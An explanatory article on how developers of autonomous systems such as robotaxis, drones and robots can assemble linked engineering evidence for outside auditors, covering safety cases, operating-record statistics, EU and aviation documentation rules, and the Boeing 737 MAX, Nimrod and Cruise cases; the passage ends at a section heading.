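# Linking the engineering evidence for autonomous systems so that an outside auditor can check it

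## Autonomous systems, their engineering records and the outside auditor

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions in a changing environment without step-by-step human direction. Driverless cars, inspection drones and some software agents are examples. Developers of such a system produce many records, including lists of hazards, requirements, design models, source code, trained neural networks, simulation results and test reports. Engineers call each of these an artifact. When a developer claims that the finished system is safe, someone outside the company often has to decide whether to believe it, relying largely on the artifacts. The problem is to link them so that an outsider can trace a safety claim to its evidence and check every step.

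Safety engineers faced this problem long before autonomy, in fields such as aircraft and railways, but autonomy makes it harder. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a 2021 guide from the British Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, distinguishes autonomous systems from automated ones by their ability to respond to situations that nobody programmed them for or anticipated. Buyers want that ability, but Dstl points out that it also makes the systems' behaviour hard to predict and vouch for.

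### A drone in a mine

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes eleven case studies that researchers discussed at a workshop in the Netherlands. One of them, ASUMI, concerns a drone that inspects underground mines so that people need not enter dangerous tunnels. GPS does not work underground, and the drone may lose its signal in flight. If that happens, it has to retrace its path and land safely by itself, a function known as return-to-home.

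Engineers design an autonomous system to work under specific conditions, which make up its operational design domain, or ODD. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, includes in the ODD any restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, plus the traffic or road features that must be present or absent. An ODD for the mine drone might set a minimum tunnel width and a limit on dust. Outside those limits, a claim such as "the drone returns safely after losing its signal" no longer applies.

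For cars, the ODD also separates automated driving from driver assistance. Both can steer and brake for long stretches, but only an automated driving system can handle every situation reasonably expected in its ODD without the driver, according to EU rules on driver assistance (EUR-Lex).

### What each stage of development leaves behind

Work on a safety-critical system usually starts with hazard analysis, in which engineers ask what could go wrong and how badly. For the mine drone, the main hazards included flying too close to a surface and hitting equipment, and the worst outcome was fire or explosion. This stage produces a hazard log.

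Engineers use the hazards to derive safety requirements, which define what the system must do or must never do. For example, one requirement might set the distance the drone has to keep from the tunnel wall. The requirements go into a specification, which should show the hazard behind each one. Engineers call a recorded relation like this between two artifacts a trace link. The drone's engineers also carried out and documented a dependent failure analysis, a search for single causes that could disable several safeguards at once.

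In the design stage, which comes next, engineers may describe the control software as a set of states with rules for moving between them. If the description has an exact mathematical meaning, it is a formal model, and a computer can check its properties exhaustively or help to prove them. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, do this for several machines, including a mail delivery robot with a rechargeable battery. The records from this stage are the model, the properties the engineers wanted to establish, and the output of the checking tools.

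Engineers then write the code, which produces source files, or train a network. A trained network has more artifacts because its behaviour comes from data, and Dstl observes that training data partly expresses the requirements. For example, a collection of labelled pictures of cats is, in effect, a specification of what counts as a cat. The artifacts therefore include the dataset, its labels and the record of the training run. They also include a description of the hardware, because a robot's computer may store numbers less precisely than the machines on which engineers trained the network. For this reason, Dstl recommends running most or all of the tests on the operational hardware where possible.

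Simulations and physical tests produce scenarios, settings and logs. The drone's engineers used Aloft, a simulator that models mines, the drone's controls and obstacles such as people, and also ran laboratory experiments with a real drone. The two kinds of test can give different results. In another of the workshop's cases, a robotic arm that grasps space debris, the engineers worked with 20 requirements and tested the system in simulation and on a physical testbed. Some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the real hardware.

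Once a system is in use, its records also include incident reports, monitoring data and records of updates. The European Commission requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to report some of this data to the authorities.

Real projects are less tidy than this sequence. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) notes that most existing standards assume a progression from requirements through design to testing before deployment, while systems that adapt in use repeat these steps many times. Dstl describes a more difficult problem with AI components. In a conventional system, engineers break a concise statement of intent into precise low-level requirements, so it is fairly clear how a low-level test result supports the high-level goal. With AI components the breakdown is much less precise. It is easy to write "notice people in the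 tunnel" but very hard to write out everything that noticing a person involves. This imprecision causes much of the difficulty in linking evidence for autonomous systems. Developers can still produce individual pieces of evidence, but in Dstl's words "they just don't join together as well".

### Verification and validation

Verification checks a system against its requirements, while validation checks that the requirements and the system suit the real use. Suppose a requirement gives the drone five seconds to turn for home after losing its signal. Timing the turn over a hundred flights is verification. Validation includes asking the miners whether a truck might park across the return route during the flight, because a drone that passes every timing test could still fly into the truck.

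Chance and colleagues warn that complete assurance may not be achievable for a system with a very large range of possible inputs. One response is to combine several methods and check whether their results agree. Researchers at Bristol used both formal verification and simulation-based testing on a robot that hands table legs to a human co-worker and should let go only when the person's gaze, hand position and grip pressure are right. This gave them a chance to catch mistakes in one method with the other.

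All of this is evidence about the product. Auditors also look for evidence about the process, meaning how the developers worked and whether they followed their own procedures. Dstl expects an honest body of evidence to include some negative findings. Developers should try to make the system misbehave, and if they find nothing negative they probably have not looked hard enough, so an auditor who receives only passes has a reason to ask more questions.

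### Trustworthy, trusted and assured

People's trust in a system does not always match its trustworthiness. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a paper for the US Institute for Defense Analyses, sets three conditions for trustworthiness. When used correctly, the system must dependably do its job well and dependably avoid doing undesirable things. The people who work with it must also dependably use it correctly. This last condition is easy to overlook. A self-driving car fails it, however good the software, if the driver must take decisive action after hours of boredom. Tate also cites image-reading systems that helped doctors identify cancers in controlled experiments, then raised costs without improving detection rates.

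Trust is an attitude, and things other than evidence can influence it. When American Airlines returned the Boeing 737 Max to service, the company publicised the passenger list of the first flight, which included the airline's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. The list may well have reassured the public, but it was irrelevant to regulators.

Tate uses a separate term, "assured", for a system in which the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence to authorise its use in specified contexts. In 2021, Tate saw machine learning as being at a similar stage to early civil engineering, when engineers often found it easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could support. External auditors work on this gap between having a trustworthy system and being able to show that it is trustworthy.

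### Who the auditors are

In the EU, a new type of car needs type-approval, in which a public body called the approval authority certifies that the type meets the technical and administrative requirements. Under *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), the authority can issue, refuse and withdraw certificates. It also designates technical services, which are organisations that carry out tests and assessments. Each member state must notify the Commission and the other states of the technical services it has approved and the procedures they may carry out, according to *Technical services*, a page from the Swedish transport agency, Transportstyrelsen. For a fully automated vehicle, either the authority or its technical service assesses the driving system.

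Written evidence seems likely to carry more weight in these assessments. UN News (2026) reported that in June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems, which require manufacturers to run audited safety management systems covering the driving system's whole life. The rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria, according to meeting reports that accompany GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's parties on 30 July 2026, and the text will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

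Notified bodies do a comparable job elsewhere in EU product law. According to the AI Act definitions listed by Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator, a conformity assessment body is a third party that tests, certifies or inspects, and it becomes a notified body once the authorities have notified it under the relevant EU law. Makers of mobile robots may deal with a notified body under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. The law firm Baker McKenzie counts autonomous mobile machinery among the new risks the EU wrote the regulation to address.

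An assessor hired by a developer, a customer or an insurer has a weaker position. The contract determines how much the assessor sees and who reads the findings. The assessor can decline to endorse the system, but that alone cannot keep it off the road.

Unlike a reviewer on the developer's staff, all of these are independent of the developer. Under Article 31 of the EU AI Act, a notified body must be independent of the provider whose high-risk system it assesses, of other operators with an economic interest in that system, and of the provider's competitors. Its top managers and assessors may not take a direct part in designing, developing or marketing high-risk AI systems, and it may not sell consultancy that could conflict with its judgement. Its staff are also bound by professional secrecy, which matters to a developer who has to show them confidential designs.

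An internal reviewer works for the company that wants to release the product, and can ask the engineer who ran a test, open any file, and remember why the team dropped a requirement. An outside auditor does not work for the company, lacks that access and memory, and depends on what the developer hands over. The records therefore have to be understandable without help from the people who made them. They also have to resist tampering. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for recording what AI agents do, notes that a software log its operator can edit is good enough for debugging, because the people who read it also made it, but not for an audit.

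### The assurance case

Developers often organise their evidence for an auditor as an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. An assurance case for safety is called a safety case. The argument begins with a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until a test result, a proof or an inspection can support each of them directly. For the mine drone, the broad claim might be that inspections pose no unacceptable risk inside the ODD. One branch would deal with collisions and end with the requirement on wall distance and the flight logs. Engineers often draw such arguments as diagrams in a standard notation. Yan and colleagues describe assurance cases as living documents that have to change as the system does.

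### Where "chain of trust" comes from

The phrase comes from computer security. When a secure computer starts, its hardware runs the first program only if that program carries a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key could have produced. The first program checks the second in the same way before running it, and the process continues through several layers. Web browsers check websites similarly, by following a series of certificates in which each issuer signs the next certificate. Both chains begin at a root, a key that the checking machine already holds and trusts without verifying.

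In safety engineering, a chain of trust is a series of links that lets an auditor check each artifact against the one before it, from a safety claim down to raw evidence. The analogy holds only in part, because some links require an engineer's judgment. Suppose the drone's developer submits a signed log of 200 simulated flights in which the drone lost its signal and came home every time. A computer can confirm almost instantly that nobody has altered the file since the developer signed it. But an engineer has to judge whether 200 flights are enough and whether the simulated tunnel resembles the real one, and two competent engineers may disagree. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* likewise treats authenticity and correctness as independent questions for AI agents, because even a log with cryptographic guarantees can include a wrong inference about how one step led to another.

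The root of the chain is also a problem. A browser already holds its root keys when checking begins, but a safety chain usually starts with a measurement made by a person or instrument, and the record may be the only sign that the measurement ever took place. According to *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026), a study of how documentation fails in the car industry, this is when people succeed in fabricating evidence. A signature is little help if the signer made up the numbers. The study's main remedy is to obtain the same quantity independently of the original author, for example through a duplicate measurement. Even then, a product can gradually stop matching the documents that describe it, which the study treats as a limit on what any system of evidence can guarantee.

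### A package without a settled name

A "trust package" is the organised set of claims, artifacts and links that a developer gives to an external auditor. No standard defines the term, and other writers use other names. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for authorising high-risk AI systems, has an "Evidence Bundle" and an "Audit Package" for much the same purpose.

The phrase is related to three older terms. A safety case report summarises a safety case and its evidence at a particular moment. A technical file is the documentation that EU product law requires a manufacturer to assemble. Certification data are the development records that an aircraft maker uses to show an aviation authority that it has met the rules. Their contents overlap a good deal, but they are not interchangeable. For example, a technical file may satisfy the law without the explicit argument around which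 a safety case report is built.

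## Why an auditor needs design evidence as well as a good operating record

A long record of operation without hurting anyone is the simplest argument for a machine's safety, but how much it can show depends on how rare the harm is. An auditor who could rely on the record alone would need no models, proofs or hazard logs, and would have little use for a trust package. A short calculation shows when the record is not enough.

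### What a clean record proves

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a death. If its death rate is a constant λ per mile, the chance of this happening is e^(−λn). By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would make this chance less than 5%. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives λ = 2.996/n, or about 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n miles, hours or flights without a failure. The true rate may be much lower, but an auditor cannot establish that from the record alone.

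Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research organisation RAND. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet at the time had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

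If there is one death, the same method gives a bound of about 4.7/n, so the fleet needs about 435 million miles. A second death raises that to nearly 580 million. Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes far more driving. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results in miles, all at 95% confidence.

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
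|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than this, after no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if it is close to this | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% lower, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

If the cars were only 5% better than people, the last figure for deaths would rise to 215 billion miles. As the cars get better, there are fewer failures to count, so their safety becomes harder to measure.

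*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises estimates like these for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. This criticism doesn't apply to the 275 million figure, which comes from the binomial distribution. The two larger figures for deaths do use the normal distribution, but both assume a fleet that has already had nearly 100 deaths, enough for the approximation to be reasonable.

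The human benchmark also changes over time. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 and about 1.20 in 2024. At the 2024 rate, the first target falls to about 250 million miles.

### Failure rates too low to measure

Reliability is harder to demonstrate by testing for airliners than for cars. Aviation engineers commonly aim for less than one catastrophic failure of a critical system per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is more than 300,000 years on one machine or more than 300 years on a thousand machines running in parallel.

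In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined the obvious ways around this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. One is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and have the versions vote. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 uses, and fail independently, they will fail together only once in ten billion uses. But experiments had found that versions written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Measuring how often they fail together would require the same test that engineers were trying to avoid.

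Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. For an observer who starts with no strong opinion, the chance that a system that has run for t hours without failure will run for another s without failure is roughly t/(t + s). A thousand failure-free hours therefore give only even odds of another thousand. An observer can justify more confidence only by starting with good reasons to trust the system, and these have to come from knowledge of its design and development.

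This is a strong argument for design evidence, but Littlewood and Strigini did not think design evidence could establish a failure rate of one in a billion hours either. Nobody could say how much a mathematical proof or a careful process lowers the failure rate. An auditor should be as suspicious of such a figure in a safety case as in a test report.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

RAND's test for deaths requires 275 million miles driven without one. By the end of June 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, but this total does not show that its cars have almost passed the test, because Waymo publishes no separate count of deaths. It groups them with serious injuries because, it says, it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

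Waymo's record on injuries is strong. It reports 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with a serious injury or a death are down by 95%, to about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58. The crash counts come from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, and outsiders can download the data and repeat the analysis. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers overall, but a higher rate in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin.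 The two studies count different kinds of crash over different years, so both may be right.

These results support a claim about ordinary driving on surface streets in five metropolitan areas. Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has driven few miles on them, and its cities get little snow. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on roads the company has mapped in advance.

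Rare conditions are a problem even inside those cities, because the strength of the evidence depends on how often the fleet has met each condition. Suppose a car meets a firefighter waving traffic onto the wrong side of the road once in a million miles. In 271 million miles, the fleet would have had about 271 such encounters. If it handled every one correctly, the failure rate could still be as high as just over 1% per encounter under the 3/n rule.

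Software updates weaken the record further. The calculation assumes one system with a constant failure rate, but Waymo pools miles from many releases because each release alone would have too little data. Miles driven on earlier releases are evidence about a new one only to the extent that the update left the relevant behaviour unchanged, and an auditor cannot determine that from mileage.

How much this matters depends on the harm. When Waymo's fleet had driven about 170 million miles in total, it was covering more than 4 million a week. In one such week, human drivers would have had about 15 injury crashes and Waymo about 3, a gap too large to attribute to chance. At that pace, a fresh run of 275 million miles without a death would take well over a year, and by then the company would probably have updated the software again.

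### The case for judging by results

Some people would still rather judge by results, for good reasons. A crash record includes dangers that the hazard analysis missed because nobody thought of them. Delaying the release of autonomous cars also leads to more deaths if they are safer than the drivers they replace. Waymo estimated that its cars, driving 4 million miles a week, were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. The company also cites a RAND modelling study, which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much better ones.

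The main difficulty is that a first release has no operating record. A developer can collect miles with a safety driver on board, but that record partly reflects the driver's skill. Somebody has to use other grounds to approve the first driverless trip, or the first trip in snow or with a new sensor. Waymo uses its safety case, not its crash record, to decide beforehand whether a release is safe enough. It uses the crash record afterwards to check whether the process works.

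Results also reveal little about causes. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that breaks the speed limit. It might have the wrong limit in memory, or it might be speeding up to avoid an accident. If neither trip ends in a crash, the two look the same in the statistics, but the car with the wrong limit will repeat its mistake wherever its information is wrong. To predict what the system will do in another city, an auditor needs the design records to find out why the car was speeding.

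Those records are useful only if they describe the real system. In the cases that follow, they did not.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX entered passenger service in May 2017 and flew for 17 months without a fatal crash. Then a Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both crashes involved MCAS, a flight-control function that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights the sensor readings were wrong, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

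In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed, in conditions airline flights rarely meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) takes both figures from Boeing's internal requirement sheets of July 2015 and March 2016.

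Boeing's safety documents did not keep up with the changes to MCAS. The Seattle Times reported in March 2019 that the safety analysis Boeing had sent to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still gave the limit as 0.6 degrees. More broadly, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that Boeing had not consistently updated either the hazard assessment or the system safety assessment as MCAS changed. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* said that Boeing also failed to repeat its safety assessments on the new logic.

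The higher limit made the pilot's reaction time critical. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond to a malfunction within 4 seconds, by which time the stabiliser would have moved just over 1 degree. With a limit of 0.6 degrees, the movement would have stopped after about 2 seconds, however slow the pilot was. With a limit of 2.5 degrees, it could continue for more than 9 seconds.

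Boeing had evidence against the assumption. In a November 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing repeatedly cited this test in internal documents but never told the FAA about it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the reaction times in the FAA's guidance.

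The FAA received information about MCAS in pieces. Boeing covered the system in two separate certification plans, and the FAA eventually delegated approval of both plans' safety analyses to Boeing staff authorised to act on its behalf. On 30 March 2016, about three hours after Boeing's managers approved the redesign, the company's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the pilot knew.

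Boeing disputes that it withheld information from the regulator. It told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, whose Democratic staff wrote the report, that it had informed the FAA of the wider operating range on numerous occasions and that FAA staff had watched the expanded MCAS in flight tests. This may well be true, but people at the FAA could have known about the new range while the safety assessment, which was supposed to show that the range was acceptable, still relied on older assumptions.

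Nothing linked the changed requirement back to the hazard assessment. A better evidence package would very probably have exposed this gap. If the assessment had recorded which version of the requirement sheet it relied on, a simple script could have flagged the assessment as out of date in March 2016. An engineer would still have had to redo the analysis, with a realistic figure for the pilot's reaction time, to show that the new limit was dangerous.

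Another missing link was between a claim and a test. In June 2016 a Boeing engineer asked what MCAS would do with faulty sensor data, and a colleague replied that it would shut down immediately. On both flights MCAS kept operating. If that answer had needed a link to a test result in the package, someone would have had to run the test or admit that there was no result.

After the crashes, the regulator asked for much of this. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) records that Boeing had to explain how its hazard assessments for the whole aircraft fitted together with those for individual systems, and how a bottom-up analysis of single and multiple failures confirmed them. Boeing also supplied a final, integrated safety assessment in August 2020. The FAA's own review (2022) listed MCAS's authority over the stabiliser as a safety issue separate from its reliance on a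 single sensor and its repeated activation.

### The Nimrod and Cruise cases

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the Nimrod Review, concluded in 2009 that fuel had probably escaped and ignited on a hot-air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the Nimrod a year or two before the fire, but it missed this danger. According to Haddon-Cave, the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they relied on that record in place of analysis. Critics of safety cases have cited the Nimrod ever since.

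In this case, the hazard log was not linked to the physical aircraft, where fuel could reach the hot duct. BAE Systems had also left many hazards open or unclassified when it handed the work over, without making this clear to its customer. A package that showed the status of every hazard, with the inspection behind each rating, would have made the unfinished work obvious to any reader. But such a package helps only if the reviewer reads it, and the independent adviser, QinetiQ, approved the work without having read BAE's reports.

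In the Cruise case, the company's record of a crash was incomplete. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's written report to NHTSA left out the dragging. Three weeks later California suspended the company's driverless permits. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had planned to show officials the video in meetings rather than describe the crash. Connection problems probably interrupted the video at some of the meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report.

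Cruise had the full video and the vehicle's data, but the regulators had no link from the written account to those files. If Cruise had been required to submit the complete log with the report, an official who compared the two would have seen the omission within minutes. Better design documents would not have revealed the omission, though a better hazard analysis might have covered the case of a car pulling over with a person underneath. Waymo's crash counts come from the same federal reporting system, so an auditor who relies on a mileage record also needs a way to check it against the vehicles' logs.

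## What a trust package contains

In the Boeing, Nimrod and Cruise cases, the company's files held facts that never reached the people who had to judge them. A trust package is meant to put such facts where an auditor will find them. No single law or standard uses exactly the fourteen items below, but the main rules for vehicles, aircraft and AI together cover them all.

### A robot with one safety requirement

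An imaginary wheeled robot inspects pumps in a factory hall. Its only safety requirement, R1, is that it must stop at least half a metre from any person, even one walking towards it. A real robot would have many more requirements, but the contents list of its trust package could have the same headings.

| Item | Question for the auditor | Entry for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| System description and ODD | What is it, and where may it work? | Top speed 1 metre per second; dry, lit pump hall; no maintenance under way |
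| Claims and argument | What does the developer claim, and why does it follow? | The robot won't injure people in the hall, because it stops in time |
| Hazard log | What could go wrong? | H1: the robot hits a person |
| Requirements | What must the system do about it? | R1, which answers H1 |
| Architecture and models | Which parts do the work, and what if one fails? | Scanner, controller and brakes; stopping-distance calculation |
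| Code and build records | Is the installed software the software that engineers reviewed? | Source version, settings and build log for release 2.3 |
| Data and training records | What did the network learn from? | 40,000 labelled scans of the hall; training log |
| Verification results | Does the system meet its requirements? | 400 stopping tests: 398 passes, 2 failures |
| Simulation credibility file | Do simulated results match real ones? | 50 simulated stops compared with 50 real ones |
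| Tool list | Which tools could have introduced or hidden an error? | Compiler, simulator and labelling program |
| Known defects and open risks | What is still wrong, and why release it anyway? | The scanner detects crouching workers too late |
| Safety management procedures | Would the company catch its own mistakes? | Rules for approving changes and investigating failures |
| Monitoring plan | How will the developer find out if it was wrong? | Weekly review of every emergency stop |
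| Index | Which versions belong together? | Version of every item above, for release 2.3 |

An auditor can use these documents to check R1 by hand. Suppose the design gives a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 1 metre per second squared. The robot needs 1.3 seconds to stop from top speed and travels 0.8 metres in that time, while a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 2.08 metres. These distances and the half-metre margin add up to 3.38 metres, so the scanner has to detect people at least that far away. The developer specifies 4 metres, which is enough.

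In both failed tests, however, a worker was crouching behind a pump. The scanner detected him from only 1 metre, and the robot stopped 20 centimetres away. In response, the developer barred the robot from the hall during maintenance. The auditor should therefore find the same problem in the test results, in the list of open risks and as a limit in the ODD, because the factory learns of the limit from the ODD.

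### The system, the claim and the hazards

A system description has to be specific enough for an auditor to notice when a use falls outside it. The European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426 requires makers of fully automated vehicles to state details such as the maximum speed, road type, area of operation and any weather limits. They must also describe anything outside the vehicle that it depends on, such as a remote operator. They must declare automated functions that are installed but switched off, because an update could otherwise switch on a function that no auditor had looked at. These functions must meet the regulation's requirements before anyone uses them.

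The top-level claim needs a measurable threshold. Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer must affirm that the system is free from unreasonable risk, meaning it does not raise the overall risk above that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. The Commission suggests an indicative figure of one death per ten million hours of operation, though manufacturers may justify another measure. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate from driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death. The manufacturer must also compare the system with human drivers both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario, so excellent performance on quiet roads can't offset poor performance at junctions.

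The Commission expects hazard analysis in two directions. From the top down, engineers start with a possible accident, such as hitting a cyclist, and look for the parts of the design that could cause it. From the bottom up, they start with a part, such as a camera, and identify the hazards its failure would create. The analysis must also cover tampering, lost connections, poor maintenance, and hazards that arise when every component works as designed, for example when low sun hides a pedestrian or a passenger misunderstands the system.

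A requirement such as "avoid pedestrians" is too vague to test. The EU version requires a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must cut its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h.

### Design, code and training records

The architecture documents show which unit performs each function and what signals pass between units. Every unit in an EU-approved system needs clear identification so that an inspector can match the part in the vehicle to the documents. For sensors, the manufacturer must also describe the surrounding material, its surface finish and critical tolerances such as the mounting angle. These details matter because a radar that works well behind one bumper may detect less behind another.

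Code and build records connect the source code that engineers reviewed to the program in the machine. A good build record includes the source version, the compiler and its settings, so that another engineer can repeat the build. The tool list matters because a faulty compiler can put an error into correct code, and a faulty test script can record a failure as a pass.

Training records serve the same purpose for a neural network. Regulation 2022/1426 specifically requires documentation of data processing only where the system keeps learning in use. Such learning is unusual in vehicles. A paper on AI in vehicle safety, summarised by the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, states that regulated safety systems do not learn in the field. Retraining creates a new version, which must be validated and assessed again. A training record therefore belongs to one release, like a build log.

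### Test results and known faults

The EU information document, which a manufacturer files with its application, has separate entries for test results, their uncertainty and their interpretation. This separation is useful because an auditor may well disagree with the developer about interpretation. In the pump-hall example, the result is 398 passes out of 400, and the two might disagree about whether the tests included enough crouching workers.

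The package also needs to explain how the tests were chosen, because a developer could pass every test by choosing easy ones. The Commission supplies a minimum set of traffic scenarios with numerical parameters, and manufacturers must document how they generated any additional scenarios. If they depart from the Commission's parameters, they must record their own measures and assumptions and support them with data from vehicles in service. They must also show that the results of simulated tests agree with those of physical tests.

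The EU list has no separate entry for failed tests or known defects, although manufacturers must have a process for tracking failures. This looks like a weakness, because a developer could report accurate aggregate results and leave the authority to discover the failures during an inspection. Aviation handles this better, as the comparison below shows.

### Procedures, monitoring and the index

Some of the package describes the company. An EU manufacturer needs a certificate for its safety management system, which covers how it manages requirements, tests, failures and releases. It must also arrange regular independent audits of its own processes, for example every two years. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment in force since March 2026, extended the duty to make safety arrangements from suppliers to any organisation involved in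 developing, manufacturing or deploying the system. This now clearly includes a company that runs a robotaxi fleet for the manufacturer.

The monitoring plan explains how the developer will learn about problems after release. Vehicles approved under the EU regulation must record events such as detected collisions, emergency manoeuvres and system failures. Each record must identify the software running at the time, which an investigator needs in order to tell which release failed.

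The index specifies the exact version of every item. If a test report is for release 2.2 and the index is for release 2.3, the auditor knows that the tests covered older software and can ask what changed. Many developers add a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, so that the auditor can detect any alteration.

### Three lists of required documents

Regulation 2022/1426 is one of several rules that specify which documents a developer must prepare. Annex IV of the EU AI Act sets out the technical documentation for high-risk AI systems. DO-178C, the main international standard for aircraft software, lists 22 kinds of "life-cycle data", from plans and source code to problem reports. The table compares the three.

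| Item | EU 2022/1426 | AI Act, Annex IV | DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|
| System description and ODD | Both, in detail | General description and intended purpose | System and software overview |
| Claims and argument | Statement of no unreasonable risk, with supporting argument | Declaration of conformity | Statement of compliance |
| Hazard log | Hazard analysis, open to inspection | Description of risk management | Left to the aircraft's system safety assessment |
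| Requirements | Specifications for normal and emergency operation | Design specifications | High-level and low-level requirements |
| Architecture and models | Component list, diagrams, software outline | System architecture | Design description |
| Code and build records | Software identification | Software versions | Source code, executable code and build instructions |
| Data and training records | Only for systems that keep learning | Origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of data | No separate item |
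| Verification results | Results, uncertainty, interpretation | Test logs and signed reports | Test cases, procedures and results |
| Simulation credibility file | Summary of assessment; simulation handbook | No separate item | No separate item |
| Tool list | Design and test tools | Third-party tools, where relevant | Development and test environment |
| Known defects and open risks | Failure-tracking process only | Limits of performance; foreseeable unintended outcomes | Problem reports, with a summary of unresolved ones |
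| Safety management procedures | Certificate and supporting documents | Risk management system | Plans and quality assurance records |
| Monitoring plan | Monitoring and reporting processes | Post-market monitoring plan | Left to airworthiness rules |
| Index | List of contents; software identification | System version and its relation to earlier ones | Configuration index |

DO-178C is strongest on code and defects. It was written for conventional software, in which engineers can trace each line of code to a requirement, and it has no entry for training data. The work it requires of a developer depends on what a software failure could cause. The most demanding of its five levels is for failures that could be catastrophic for the aircraft.

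Annex IV is strongest on data, but it doesn't apply directly to most vehicles and aircraft. The AI Act leaves these products to their own approval laws, which lawmakers are supposed to bring into line with it over time. Annex IV does apply directly to systems such as AI safety components in water or electricity networks. Under the Act as passed in 2024, the duties on such systems start on 2 August 2026, and those on AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so a developer needs to check the current consolidated text before planning around either date.

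### Rules that ask for a safety case

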